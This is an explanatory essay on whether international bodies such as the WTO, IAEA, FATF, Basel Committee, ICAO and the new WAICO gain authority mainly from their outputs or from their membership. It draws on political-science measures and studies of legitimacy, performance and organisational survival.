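# Outputs and membership as sources of authority for international bodies, with the WTO and IAEA as models for AI

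## What it means for an international body to have authority

An international body is an organisation that states set up, by treaty or looser agreement, to act on a shared concern. Examples include the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the rules of world trade and decides complaints between its members, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. When such a body finds against a government, the government sometimes changes its laws and sometimes ignores the finding. Political scientists have argued for decades over why, and the question now has practical importance because governments are founding organisations for artificial intelligence. Two common answers are the number of states that have joined the body and what it has produced, such as rules, rulings, inspections, assessments and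 training.

Both answers appeared in the summer of 2026. On 16 July, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial...* (2026). WAICO's supporters pointed to its membership. By November, a ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was citing 38 founding members as evidence of an active international response and inviting more countries to join, according to 曹 and 孙 (2026) in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. In *WAICO 2026 Signals a Shift in Global Tech Governance* (2026), the columnist Hasan Muhammad saw unilateral governance giving way to "something more representative". The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat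 at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

Bilal Habib Qazi, an analyst in Islamabad who broadly welcomed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), wrote in Asia Times (2026) that "the test now shifts from speeches to delivery", meaning delivery of the training places, cooperation centres and technology transfers that China had promised. Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thought WAICO looked mostly like a container for projects that China already ran with individual governments.

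Some of these people were talking about who backed WAICO and others about what it would do, so they were not quite contradicting each other. It remained unclear how either its backing or its work would get a government or an AI company to behave differently.

### What states join, and how

Most treaty bodies have the same few parts. *How We Apply the Coding Scheme* (Hooghe and Marks 2017) compares the arrangement to that of a modern state. Every member has a seat in the assembly, or plenary, which usually makes the final decision on membership and changes to the treaty. An executive, often called a council or board, carries out decisions. A permanent secretariat of international civil servants gathers information and prepares meetings, and some bodies also have a tribunal or panels for disputes. The IAEA has a General Conference of all its members, a smaller Board of Governors, and a secretariat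 that employs the inspectors. Founders leave out dispute settlement more often than any other part. In 2010, twenty-seven of the bodies in Hooghe and Marks's sample had no third-party procedure for it. The secretariat often drafts the budget, but the members vote on it and pay for it, so a large contributor can use its funding to put pressure on a body without leaving.

To join an international body, a state first has a minister or ambassador sign the body's treaty. Signing shows an intention to join and, under general treaty law, obliges the state not to undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The terms bind the state only once it ratifies the treaty, usually after its parliament has agreed. The treaty takes effect once the required number of states, set in its text, have ratified it. States that join later accede, which amounts to signing and ratifying in one step. Leaving normally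 requires written notice and a waiting period, which is six months for the WTO.

The difference between signing and ratifying matters when counting members. The 38 states on Guo's list had signed, but in the same statement Guo described China as the first to ratify. The day after the Shanghai ceremony, RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, already listed 29 "member states".

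Ratification also leaves long-standing members of the same body under different rules. Trade β Blog's *Is it time for WTO members to rethink how ratifications work?* (2023) reports that two neighbouring WTO members, Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, were applying different versions of the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. Côte d'Ivoire applied the amended text and Ghana the old one, purely because Ghana had not ratified the amendment.

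### Influence, authority and legitimacy

Influence is any effect a body has on what states or companies do, whatever the reason. A government that cuts spending to qualify for a loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) is under the IMF's influence even if its finance minister thinks the IMF's economics are wrong. The government would probably do the same for a private lender offering the same terms.

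Authority is a narrower kind of influence, in which others treat the body's decisions or findings as a reason to act. Suppose a government ignores a trading partner's lawyers when they argue that a tariff is unlawful, but withdraws the tariff because a WTO panel rules it unlawful on the same grounds. The legal argument is the same, so the government is responding to the panel's authority. Real cases are less clear because the government may also fear retaliation, in which case it is responding to both authority and pressure.

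Legitimacy is the belief that a body has the right to exercise authority. Michael Caster of the rights group ARTICLE 19, another of the CEIAS contributors, warned that Serbia's signature lent WAICO "early legitimacy". WAICO had not yet issued anything for anyone to defer to, so on Caster's account a body can have some legitimacy before it has any authority. The IMF shows that a body can also have influence over countries that question its legitimacy. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal literature review, reports that developing countries complain that they have too few votes at the IMF and that its loan conditions are too strict as a result. Those that need the money accept the conditions anyway. The SNS Democracy Council, a Swedish research panel, likewise assesses global governance on three separate questions: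 whether organisations have the power to make and enforce policy, whether they reduce the problems they deal with, and whether citizens and elites regard them as legitimate.

An international body can have authority even if its members sometimes disobey it. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, point out that drivers also break speed limits. In their view, authority depends on people generally accepting the rules about what happens to those who disobey. Their later definition of political authority is stricter than the one above because it rests on "a recognized obligation to obey". It excludes a scientific assessment that ministries rely on but nobody has to follow, which counts as authority here because the ministries treat the finding as a reason to act.

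### Where authority comes from, and how to score it

Barnett and Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, complained that scholars had many theories of why states create international bodies but had paid little attention to what the bodies do afterwards. They start from the sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, in which people defer to an office that works by impersonal rules, largely regardless of who set it up. *Rules for the World* (Barnett and Finnemore 2004) adds three sources of authority. Authority is delegated when states have given the body a task, as when the UN Security Council sends peacekeepers. It is moral when the body acts for a principle that many people share, as the UN refugee agency does. It is expert when the body's staff know things that others need to know, which is how people usually justify the authority of the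 IMF's economists.

Delegated authority depends heavily on which member states granted it, while a body must earn expert authority through the quality of its outputs. Moral authority does not fit either membership or outputs very well, because it depends on the body appearing to serve something other than its members' interests, and a long list of members does not show that.

This kind of authority also extends beyond orders and rulings. Barnett and Finnemore argue that bureaucracies create categories, such as "refugee", and define shared tasks, such as "development", and that governments then organise their own work around them. But a bureaucracy may become so attached to its rules and procedures that it stops responding to the people it was meant to help, so an organisation can be busy without being respected.

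Barnett and Finnemore describe authority but do not quantify it. The standard tool for doing so is the Measure of International Authority, which Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2017) built in *From Scoring to Aggregation* by reading the treaties and rules of procedure of 76 bodies for the years 1950 to 2010. It scores delegation and pooling separately. States *delegate* authority to an independent body, such as a secretariat or a court, and *pool* it in a collective body where they can outvote one another. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and is an average over six areas: admitting members, suspending them, amending the constitution, setting the budget, dealing with members that do not pay, and making policy.

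For delegation, each area gets

(agenda-setting + final decision + dispute settlement) ÷ 3.

The agenda-setting score averages the participating bodies' independence from governments. A secretariat whose officials swear an oath of independence scores 1, and an assembly of government delegates scores 0. The final-decision score is that of the most independent body the decision has to pass through. The dispute-settlement score averages seven features, including whether members can opt out, whether rulings are binding, and whether judges sit permanently.

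The pooling score depends on how states vote. An area scores 0 if each state decides for itself, 0.33 for consensus, 0.66 for a supermajority and 1 for a simple majority. The researchers multiply this by a weight that shrinks if the decision is not fully binding or needs ratification at home. For the final stage of a decision, they score the least majoritarian body involved, because that is where a government can most easily block it. A policy that passes by simple majority but is only conditionally binding (a weight of 0.75) and binds only the states that ratify it (0.5) scores 1 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, while a consensus decision that binds every state at once scores 0.33. The conditions governments usually attach can therefore bring the score for majority voting close to that for consensus.

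Among 51 bodies that existed from 1975 to 2010, both kinds of authority grew, with average delegation rising from 0.16 to 0.24 and average pooling from 0.29 to 0.35. The two were only weakly correlated across all 76 bodies in 2010 (0.14), and the WTO is unusual in scoring high on both. The IAEA is among the bodies that pool most, and can suspend a member by a two-thirds vote of its Board and General Conference. The International Maritime Organization adopts shipping rules by simple majority but gives its staff of about 300 little independent say. The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation, which requires consensus for every decision, scores almost zero on both.

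All of this describes formal rules, which can overstate or understate a body's authority in practice. The WTO's appeals court has lacked the judges to hear cases since December 2019, although the treaty text that created it has not changed. Judged by formal rules alone, a body like the UN's climate science panel would have little authority because its reports bind nobody, even though ministries use them.

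### Outputs, results and legitimacy

"Delivery", the word Qazi's article uses, covers outputs, outcomes and impact. An output is something the body produces, such as a rule, ruling, inspection finding, assessment, standard or service. An outcome is the resulting change in behaviour or in the world. Impact is the part of that change that would not have happened without the output, measured against the problem the body exists to deal with.

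In Shanghai, China promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and research. Because the promise was China's, a course would be an output of WAICO only if WAICO ran it, and not if a Chinese ministry did. If an official who took WAICO's course went home and rewrote the rules by which a health ministry buys AI systems, the new rules would be an outcome. The impact would be any improvement in the clinics that the ministry would not have managed without the course.

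Each step is harder to establish than the one before. OECD guidance on evaluating international instruments separates a review of whether members use an instrument from an evaluation of its impact. A review of use is simple and cheap, and helps promote compliance. An impact evaluation gives stronger evidence, but it is expensive and requires attributing results to causes, which an international organisation may lack the information or control to do. Bodies therefore tend to report outputs. A body's survival is even weaker evidence than its outputs. United Nations University (2026) notes that international organisations very rarely cease to exist, and looks instead at whether they still convene the relevant actors and produce outputs.

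The distinction matters because the best-known theory of legitimacy uses "output" in a different sense. Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist who wrote mainly about the European Union, distinguished input legitimacy from output legitimacy. With input legitimacy, people accept a decision because they, or representatives they chose, helped to make it. With output legitimacy, they accept it because it solves a problem they have. Scharpf's "output" is therefore closer to outcome and impact as defined above than to the reports a body produces. In these terms, Guterres's argument was about input and Qazi's was about output.

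Vivien Schmidt later added "throughput", the quality of the process between input and output: whether officials are competent and accountable, whether outsiders can see what they do, and whether they consult the people affected. Schmidt argued that input and output can partly make up for each other. Good procedure can't make up for excluding people or failing at the job, but secretive or corrupt procedure damages both input and output.

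Scharpf and Schmidt had citizens in mind, and membership of an international body is a weak form of input because a state can hold a seat without having a real say. In a survey summarised by Forethought, people who work at international organisations saw regional bodies as more legitimate than global ones and better at solving problems. Deliberation before decisions helped with both, while autonomous secretariats were associated with better problem-solving and consensus rules with worse. These respondents therefore did not favour bodies with broader membership, but they were insiders giving opinions, the summary is second-hand and comes from a rough research note, and regional and global bodies differ in more than size.

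### Three claims in one sentence

"Authority comes from outputs, not membership" can mean at least three things, and evidence against one may leave the others standing.

The claim that an international body's authority comes from its outputs can mean that, historically, the bodies governments and companies now defer to gained their standing by producing things others found useful. This causal claim is weakened if governments deferred to a body before it had produced much, or if its outputs went unused until powerful states joined and then began to change behaviour without having improved. Since membership and outputs tend to grow together, the useful cases for testing the claim are those in which only one of them changed.

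The claim that authority comes from outputs can also mean that differences in output explain more of the variation in deference between bodies than differences in membership size do. Comparing two bodies with similar outputs but very different membership sizes would test this. If the larger body regularly received more deference, that would be evidence against the claim.

The available statistics count somewhat against this version. Across 72 bodies in 2010, Hooghe and Marks found that those with more members had more delegation and more pooling, after controlling for the range of policies a body handles, how democratic its members are, how unequal they are in power, and whether votes are weighted. They argue that each additional veto raises the risk of deadlock, so states in large bodies have more reason to give up theirs. A body of three to six states typically requires unanimity in all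 six decision areas, while a global one drops it in at least two or three. But Hooghe and Marks were explaining formal rules, and governments that can be outvoted may still not do what the body decides.

A headcount is also a crude measure of membership, because it gives Tuvalu the same weight as the United States. When people say that membership matters, they may mean coverage, the share of the governed activity (such as world trade or the development of the most capable AI models) that the members account for. Evidence that coverage drives deference would show that membership is a source of authority, but not that the number of members is.

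Finally, the sentence can be advice to founders to produce a few good outputs before collecting signatures. This does not follow from the other two claims. Inspections may have built the IAEA's standing, but inspectors can only enter a country whose government has agreed to let them in, so some membership had to come first. Voting rules also involve a trade-off between attracting members and producing decisions. According to Forethought, unanimity makes it easier to persuade states to join and tends to bring high compliance, but it slows decisions. Majority voting is faster but puts off states that expect to lose. Founders who recruit widely by promising everyone a veto may later be unable to pass rules. Two kinds of case would count against the advice: bodies that started broad and became productive without shedding members or vetoes, and small, productive clubs whose work outsiders rejected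 because they had no part in it.

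## The argument that outputs create authority

According to this argument, a body gains authority in stages. It first produces something, such as a list of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Other people then use it in their own decisions, as when a compliance officer at a bank checks the list before opening an account. Once enough banks do this, companies in a listed country find it slower and more expensive to move money abroad, and their government can no longer easily ignore the list. After some years, bankers act on the list without asking whether each listing is right. Governments see that the list works and give the body more to do.

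### What each step needs

Quality comes first, and it depends on who will use the work. A bank supervisor needs a formula that ordinary staff can calculate from a bank's accounts, and a compliance officer needs a list of names. International bodies often fail to produce such usable work because their members cannot agree on anything definite. The United States set up the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC) in 1948 to administer Marshall Plan aid, and the OEEC's decisions mattered while there was aid to share out. When the money ran down in the later 1950s, governments kept meeting, but their talks on a European free trade area failed and the organisation produced less that mattered, as Gray (2026) recounts in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*.

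The body's work must then change a decision that somebody outside it makes. The International Labour Organization (ILO) has been writing conventions on working conditions for a century, but *Beyond Institutional Design* (Lall, 2017) reports that ratification rates for most of them had fallen below 20 percent of member states. This figure probably understates their use, since a government can copy a convention into its labour law without ratifying it, but it is still very low for the organisation's main product.

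Ignoring the work harms a target only if the people who use it control something the target wants, and if the body repeats the exercise. A government can ignore one bad report much more easily than a list published three times a year. Even then, some targets have little to lose. North Korea, which does almost no ordinary banking with the rest of the world, has stayed on the money-laundering blacklist for more than a decade.

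A body has influence rather than authority if countries comply only to avoid the consequences, as when a finance minister changes the law only to get off a list. People defer to a body routinely when they act on its findings without rechecking the evidence, and they will do so only while they believe that the findings would be the same whichever country was involved. If a powerful member can keep itself or its friends off the list, bankers and ministers have good reason to judge for themselves again.

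States extend a body's work when they like what it has done and can agree on what should come next. In the 1950s the World Bank mostly lent for infrastructure and energy projects. Under George Woods, its president from 1963 to 1968, economic research became central to its lending, and by the early 1970s the Bank was regularly producing analysis and policy work alongside its loans, according to Gray. But effective bodies also provoke opposition. The United States blocked the appointment of WTO appeals judges largely because it objected to their rulings.

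### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 governments founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to combat money laundering, and it later began to combat the financing of terrorism too. It has no treaty, and its 40 Recommendations are not law. When Indonesia joined in October 2023, the FATF reached 40 members: 38 countries and territories, and two regional organisations, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. The 38 include Russia, which the other members had suspended that February. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the FATF's standards, most of them through nine regional bodies built on the same model.

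The FATF's main product is the mutual evaluation. A team of officials from other countries reads a country's laws, visits its regulators, police and banks, and grades whether the laws match each of the 40 Recommendations and whether the system achieves 11 practical results, such as convicting launderers and confiscating their money. The members then discuss the report and approve it by consensus. A country with serious gaps gets time to fix them. If it doesn't fix them, the FATF may put it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, with an action plan and deadlines. The FATF puts the worst cases on a "black list" and asks all countries to apply extra checks or countermeasures against them. Since October 2022, the countries on the black list have been Iran, Myanmar and North Korea.

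FATF listings affect non-members through banks. Suppose a bank in Frankfurt handles euro payments for a smaller bank in a listed country. German supervisors expect the Frankfurt bank to take the listing into account, so it asks for more documents, charges more, or closes the account. The listed country never agreed to any of this. The Frankfurt banker does not have to think the FATF is right, because the risk of a fine from German supervisors is reason enough to act.

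The FATF put Pakistan, which is not a member, on its grey list in June 2018. Pakistan's parliament passed a series of laws against money laundering and terrorist financing in 2020, and the FATF took the country off the list in October 2022. In 2021, IMF economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Countries tend to be listed when their institutions are already in trouble, so it is hard to be sure how much of the fall the listing itself causes.

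The FATF reported in 2022 that 76 percent of assessed countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36 percent in 2012. Countries scored much worse on practical results. The evaluations have therefore changed many countries' laws, but it is far less clear how much they have reduced money laundering.

The FATF is good evidence against the idea that authority depends on the number of members. In 2000 and 2001 it blacklisted 23 jurisdictions, none of which belonged to it, and by October 2006 all of them had done enough to be removed. It is weaker evidence against the idea that authority depends on how much of the financial system the members cover, because its members included the governments that supervise New York, London, Frankfurt and Tokyo. If 40 states without those financial centres had published the same lists, few banks would have had reason to act on them.

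The FATF's independence is also incomplete. It has grey-listed some of its own members, including Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. It has never listed the United States, although its 2016 evaluation gave the country the lowest possible grade on identifying the real owners of companies. Other American scores were high, so the rules did not call for a listing, but listed countries might still doubt that the FATF treats all its members equally.

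### The Basel Committee

The central bank governors of ten rich countries set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt caused losses abroad. Its members are 45 central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. Under its charter, the committee's decisions have no legal force, and each member has to write them into domestic rules.

The committee's best-known output is a minimum for the capital that a bank must hold, meaning the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The 1988 version, Basel I, required

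capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8 percent.

A bank needed $8 million of capital to back a $100 million loan to a company, because such loans counted in full. Home mortgages of the same value counted at half, so they required $4 million, and bonds issued by rich countries' governments counted at zero. The rule was easy to copy because supervisors anywhere could do this arithmetic.

More than 100 countries eventually adopted the first Basel accord. The Basel Committee had only about a dozen member countries for most of that time and did not admit China, India, Brazil and other large emerging economies until 2009, so growth in membership cannot explain the spread. In 2018 staff of the Financial Stability Institute, which trains bank supervisors, reviewed 100 jurisdictions outside the committee and found that most had adopted, or were adopting, at least parts of the later standards, Basel II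 and Basel III.

Countries outside the committee had several reasons to adopt its capital ratio. A bank that wants a branch in New York or London must show supervisors there that its home authorities regulate it properly. Credit-rating agencies and lenders compare capital ratios, and IMF and World Bank teams assess countries against the committee's principles for supervision. Adopting the ratio also saves a small central bank the work of designing its own rule. Some governments surely adopted it for appearances and lack the staff to check how their banks calculate it, and counts of adopting countries do not distinguish them from the rest.

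The history of the 1988 rule gives some support to sceptics who think that power leads to outputs rather than the other way round. American and British regulators wanted higher capital requirements but feared that their banks would lose business to foreign competitors, especially Japanese ones. In January 1987 they announced a common standard between themselves and implied that foreign banks in their markets might have to meet it too. The committee's other members agreed to a version for all members within about a year. On this reading, the committee was productive because the two governments that controlled the most important financial centres wanted a common standard.

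The sceptic is probably right that power explains how the rule came to exist, but power explains less well why the rule spread so widely. Many of the countries that adopted it had no banks in New York or London to protect. They could have ignored it with few consequences, and they seem to have adopted it because it was simple, respectable and ready to use.

The committee still depends on its largest member, the United States. American regulators proposed rules in 2023 to complete Basel III, but the rules stalled after fierce opposition from banks. In January 2025 Britain's regulator postponed its own version to January 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans. The European Union also postponed the part that covers banks' trading. The standard had not changed, but supervisors had become less sure that others would apply it.

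### The duty to report departures in civil aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has 193 member states, but it is relevant here because of how its standards take effect. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, a state that finds it impracticable to follow a standard may depart from it but must notify ICAO immediately. If ICAO amends a standard and a state does not intend to adopt the change, the state has 60 days to give notice. ICAO then informs all the other states.

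Under this duty, a state that does nothing is telling other states that it complies. Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) that this duty, rather than any sanction, led nearly all states to adopt ICAO's standards, through "a compliance culture sustained by peer visibility". Huang was arguing for WAICO as a treaty body with binding powers and gave no compliance figures. ICAO has complained for years that many states fail to report their differences from its standards, which suggests that peer visibility has less effect on compliance than Huang supposes.

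Under other articles of the same convention, states must recognise one another's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates only if the rules behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards, so a state that falls short risks having its documents refused. In 2015 ICAO's auditors raised a serious concern about how Thailand certified its airlines, and Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights. Like the bank in Frankfurt, the aviation authorities in Tokyo and Seoul controlled access to something valuable and used an international body's finding to decide who got it.

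Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of expert essays on models for governing AI, treats standard-setting as a function that ICAO, the FATF and the IAEA share. Its editors conclude that choosing the right functions for AI matters more than choosing a body to imitate. That is sensible but incomplete. ICAO and the FATF also had airports and banks to act on what they produced, and founders who copied only the function would leave that part out.

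### Counting outputs

Three bodies chosen because they are influential cannot show that outputs generally create authority. A fairer test would compare many bodies, which requires a measure of output. *The Performance of International Organizations* (Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues, 2015), a conference paper that became a journal article in 2016, proposed counting a body's decisions over a period and adjusting for the length of the texts, the breadth of the mandate and the number of meetings. It also proposed recording which subjects the decisions cover, whether they set rules or distribute money, whether they are binding, and whom they address.

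They prefer output to compliance partly because compliance rates can mislead, since members can easily comply with a body that asks for almost nothing. Output varies widely between bodies. Some issue a single declaration after an annual summit, while the World Health Assembly and the EU's Council of Ministers take dozens or hundreds of decisions a year.

However, the number of outputs a body produces is a poor guide to how much they are used, and Tallberg and colleagues accept that a high output need not change anyone's behaviour. The UN General Assembly passes hundreds of resolutions a year, whereas the Basel Committee has issued three main versions of its capital standard since 1988. Measuring the Committee's authority would require counting the supervisors who wrote its capital ratio into their rules, and nobody has done that kind of counting across a large sample of bodies.

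Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, came closer by asking whether the meetings led to anything. The study covers 70 international organisations that promote free trade among their members, from 1948 to 2013. For each year, Gray predicted how much the members would trade with one another from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and any shared language, border or colonial past. An organisation counted as alive if it met at least once that year and its members traded at least as much as predicted. It was a "zombie" if it was active but its members traded less than predicted, and dead if the standard yearbook of international organisations listed it as inactive or left it out. About 52 percent were alive, 38 percent zombies and 10 percent dead.

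So more than a third of these bodies kept their offices and meetings going with little sign of progress on trade. The label is harsh in some cases, because trade also depends on wars and roads, and a body may be useful in some other way. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little on trade after 1975 but turned to security in 1990, and Gray notes that many regard the peacekeeping arrangements it developed as Africa's most effective.

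Gray found that organisations were more likely to be alive if their secretariats could act independently in practice and if their headquarters were in attractive cities. Gray measured attractiveness by the hardship pay that the US State Department gives its staff in each city, and used it as a proxy for the ability to recruit good people. The Southern African Development Community is based in Gaborone, which carries no hardship premium. The premium for Lusaka, where a rival trade body with many of the same members has its headquarters, rose from 10 percent in 1997 to 20 percent in 2007. Hardship pay also reflects poverty and crime in the host country, so the measure may reflect more than the quality of the staff. Organisations whose members had larger economies were also more likely to be alive, which fits the suspicion that international bodies are strong because their member states are.

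### Independence and performance

The claim that a body needs to be independent of its members has better statistical support. Lall compared 53 organisations, using ratings that the British, Australian, Danish, Dutch and Swedish governments published between 2008 and 2013 when deciding which bodies deserved their aid money. Most of the ratings covered results, value for money and management. The five governments' ratings broadly agreed and tended to match surveys that included developing countries.

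Lall then scored each body's autonomy from 0 to 6, once based on its written rules and once based on what happened in practice, using a survey of the organisations' heads. A body gained points if its staff proposed policies, drafted the budget and set the agenda for its governing board, if the board decided by majority vote, and if more of its money came from sources other than governments. The two scores were only loosely correlated (0.35).

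Practical autonomy predicted performance, but autonomy in the written rules did not. Each extra point of practical autonomy was associated with an average performance rating about 0.11 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, after controlling for the body's age, staff numbers and whether it had field offices. The figure for autonomy in the written rules was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. Scores that researchers derive from treaties, such as the Measure of International Authority, may therefore not predict performance.

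Two UN food agencies illustrate the difference. At the time of the study, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme (WFP) each had almost every state as a member, about 4,000 staff, a mandate to improve food security, and rules that gave staff wide discretion. Among the 50 bodies that the British or Australian government rated, the WFP ranked eighth and the FAO fifth from the bottom.

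At the FAO, committees of government delegates had taken over the drafting of programmes and budgets, and the governing bodies decided almost everything by consensus, even where the constitution called for a vote. Food-exporting countries, led by the United States, vetoed staff plans for a world food reserve in the 1940s because they feared lower prices. At the WFP, staff wrote their own plans and budgets, and during the Cold War they got projects approved in Cuba, Nicaragua and Vietnam despite American opposition. The two agencies had nearly identical memberships, so the number of members cannot explain the difference. Part of it may come from the type of work, because a donor can see a delivery of food more easily than the benefit of agricultural statistics.

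Lall also considered whether good performance produces autonomy because governments leave successful bodies alone. Lall reasoned that past success does not make a subject more technical, and so used only the part of each body's autonomy that the technical difficulty of its work could predict. That part was still linked to performance, which makes reverse causation less likely to be the whole explanation. However, the method assumes that expertise helps a body only by keeping governments at a distance. Expert staff may also do better work, and Lall concedes that no data can rule this out.

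These findings also don't show that outputs create authority. A government that rates the WFP highly will probably give it more money and more to do, which is the last step in the sequence, but that doesn't mean the government accepts the WFP's judgement on anything it would rather decide for itself. More than three-quarters of the bodies in Lall's sample worked in at least one of five fields (development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid and health) where international bodies mostly help governments rather than constrain them.

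### Survival

If useful work made international bodies hard to do without, productive ones should also last longer. Many bodies do end, despite their reputation for immortality. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, cite a count in which 218 of the 561 organisations created since 1815, or 39 percent, no longer exist. They drew a random sample of 150, stratified by type, and followed it to 2014. Only secretariat size made a significant difference to whether a body died outright; wars between members, economic crises and flexible treaty terms did not. Bodies whose members wanted different things were more likely to be replaced by a successor.

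A large staff may help a body survive by producing more or by lobbying for its survival, and the study does not separate the two. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge a good argument that bodies are strong, and therefore survive, because major powers invest in them, but they decline to take sides. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2021) puts more weight on events. *What Kills International Organizations?* combined statistics for 1815 to 2016 with case studies and found that outside shocks were a leading cause of death. Size does not guarantee survival either. Major bodies end much less often than minor ones, but Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, identified 21 that had died since 1815.

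None of this shows whether anyone defers to the organisations that survive. Gray points out that a dormant organisation can be worth keeping because it cheaply preserves legal powers and institutional memory until governments want them again. The OEEC was dormant for a time before its members turned it into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in 1961 and gave it new work on economic data and country reviews. They might have closed it if they had judged it by its output in 1958.

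### Results and procedure in public opinion

The argument from outputs also implies that results matter more to a body's legitimacy than procedure does. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, tested this with a survey experiment on about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. They asked about the UN Security Council, the UN climate convention and the IMF. They assigned people at random to treatment and control groups, so they could isolate how particular qualities of each body affected whether people thought it legitimate. These qualities were how democratic, expert and fair the body was, both in its procedure and in its performance.

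Procedure and performance both affected citizens' beliefs about legitimacy, as did all three qualities within each. More of these qualities mattered for the economic body than for the security body, and the fewest mattered for the climate body. Dellmuth and colleagues conclude that legitimacy should not be reduced to a single source. The experiment covers only ordinary citizens, who do not decide whether a bank closes an account or a ministry adopts a capital rule, but their beliefs can still matter when a government has to defend an unpopular international decision at home.

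In earlier research, Tana Johnson found that international bodies are seen as less legitimate when they give major states such as the United States and Russia a special say in decisions. This finding bears on small clubs such as the Basel Committee, since most of the governments that apply its capital rules have no vote on them.

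## The argument that membership creates authority

On the view that authority comes from membership, governments defer to a body mainly because most other governments have joined it, and the same rules would carry much less weight if only a dozen states had issued them. The Basel Committee's small membership would then be a weakness that good technical work could hide for a while but not fix.

### Why wide membership might matter

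A rule can gain force simply because others follow it, as with the standard shipping container. A port with cranes for that container can exchange cargo with every other port that has them, so the standard becomes more useful to each port as others adopt it. Even a port that would have preferred a different size then has good reason to use the standard one. A body with many members can start this process quickly, because if a hundred governments adopt a rule on the same day, none of them has to wait and see whether others will adopt it.

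But ports benefit when other ports use the container standard, whether or not those ports' governments belong to the body that wrote it. The Basel Committee's capital ratio likewise spread far beyond its members. Ports also differ in size, and most would rather exchange containers with one large port, such as Shanghai, than with many small ones. Some rules don't become more useful to follow when others adopt them. A country gains when its neighbours cut their pollution, but their cuts don't make its own cuts more useful to it.

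A body that includes nearly every state can also claim to speak for all of them, which a club of rich countries cannot do. The claim matters most for things that nobody owns, such as the high seas or the atmosphere. WAICO's supporters make a similar claim, although WAICO has far fewer members.

Near-universal membership does not guarantee attendance, however. The International Seabed Authority (ISA), which regulates mining of the deep ocean floor, has about 170 members. *The seabed is not a no-man's land* (Petrovich, 2026), a commentary that defends the ISA, reports that only 85 member states sent delegates to its 2026 session. A universal body also includes members on all sides of a dispute, so it may find it hardest to take a position on the questions where speaking for everyone would matter most.

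Wide membership also leaves fewer places to escape the rules. A shipowner who dislikes one country's safety rules can register the ship in another. The number of members matters here, not just their size, because a small country can be as good a refuge as a large one. If 190 countries exchange information about bank accounts and three do not, a tax evader can still hide money in any of those three.

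However, members can often make it less useful to operate from a non-member country. A fishing boat may fly the flag of a country outside the fishing agreements, but it still has to land and sell its catch. *Combating unregulated mining* (Wang, 2026) describes how port controls, market restrictions and limits on subsidies put pressure on such fleets, and proposes similar measures against seabed mining outside the ISA. Wang regards the fishing measures as a success, which is generous given how much illegal fishing continues. The members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, went further by banning trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Both methods depend on which ports and markets the members control.

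Finally, states resist rules they had no part in writing. Developing countries saw the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, as a rich countries' club. In 1964 they got an alternative, the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), which Forethought says was the first organisation to vote in formal political blocs. Something similar happened with corporate tax. In 2016 the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, opened its work on tax avoidance to any country that would accept the minimum standards it had already agreed. More than 100 joined, but in November 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 125 to 48, on a proposal from African states, to start work on a separate UN tax convention.

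Excluded states often have less effect than this suggests. UNCTAD never replaced the GATT, and most of the countries that had wanted UNCTAD later joined the GATT or the WTO. Many of the governments that voted for a UN tax convention also stayed in the OECD's group. But the tax dispute suggests that states want to help write the rules, and that membership offered after the rules are written is a poor substitute.

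### Counting the activity instead of the members

Several of the replies above turn on who the members are, and a headcount does not record that. Coverage does. If sᵢ is member i's share of the activity that a body governs, then for a body with n members

coverage = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ.

Suppose five countries account for 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of some activity, and a hundred others account for 0.2 percent each. A body with all hundred small countries covers 20 percent of the activity, while a body with only the five larger ones covers 75 percent. If the largest country left the second body, recruiting all hundred small countries would not make up the loss, because together they account for 20 percent and it accounts for 25.

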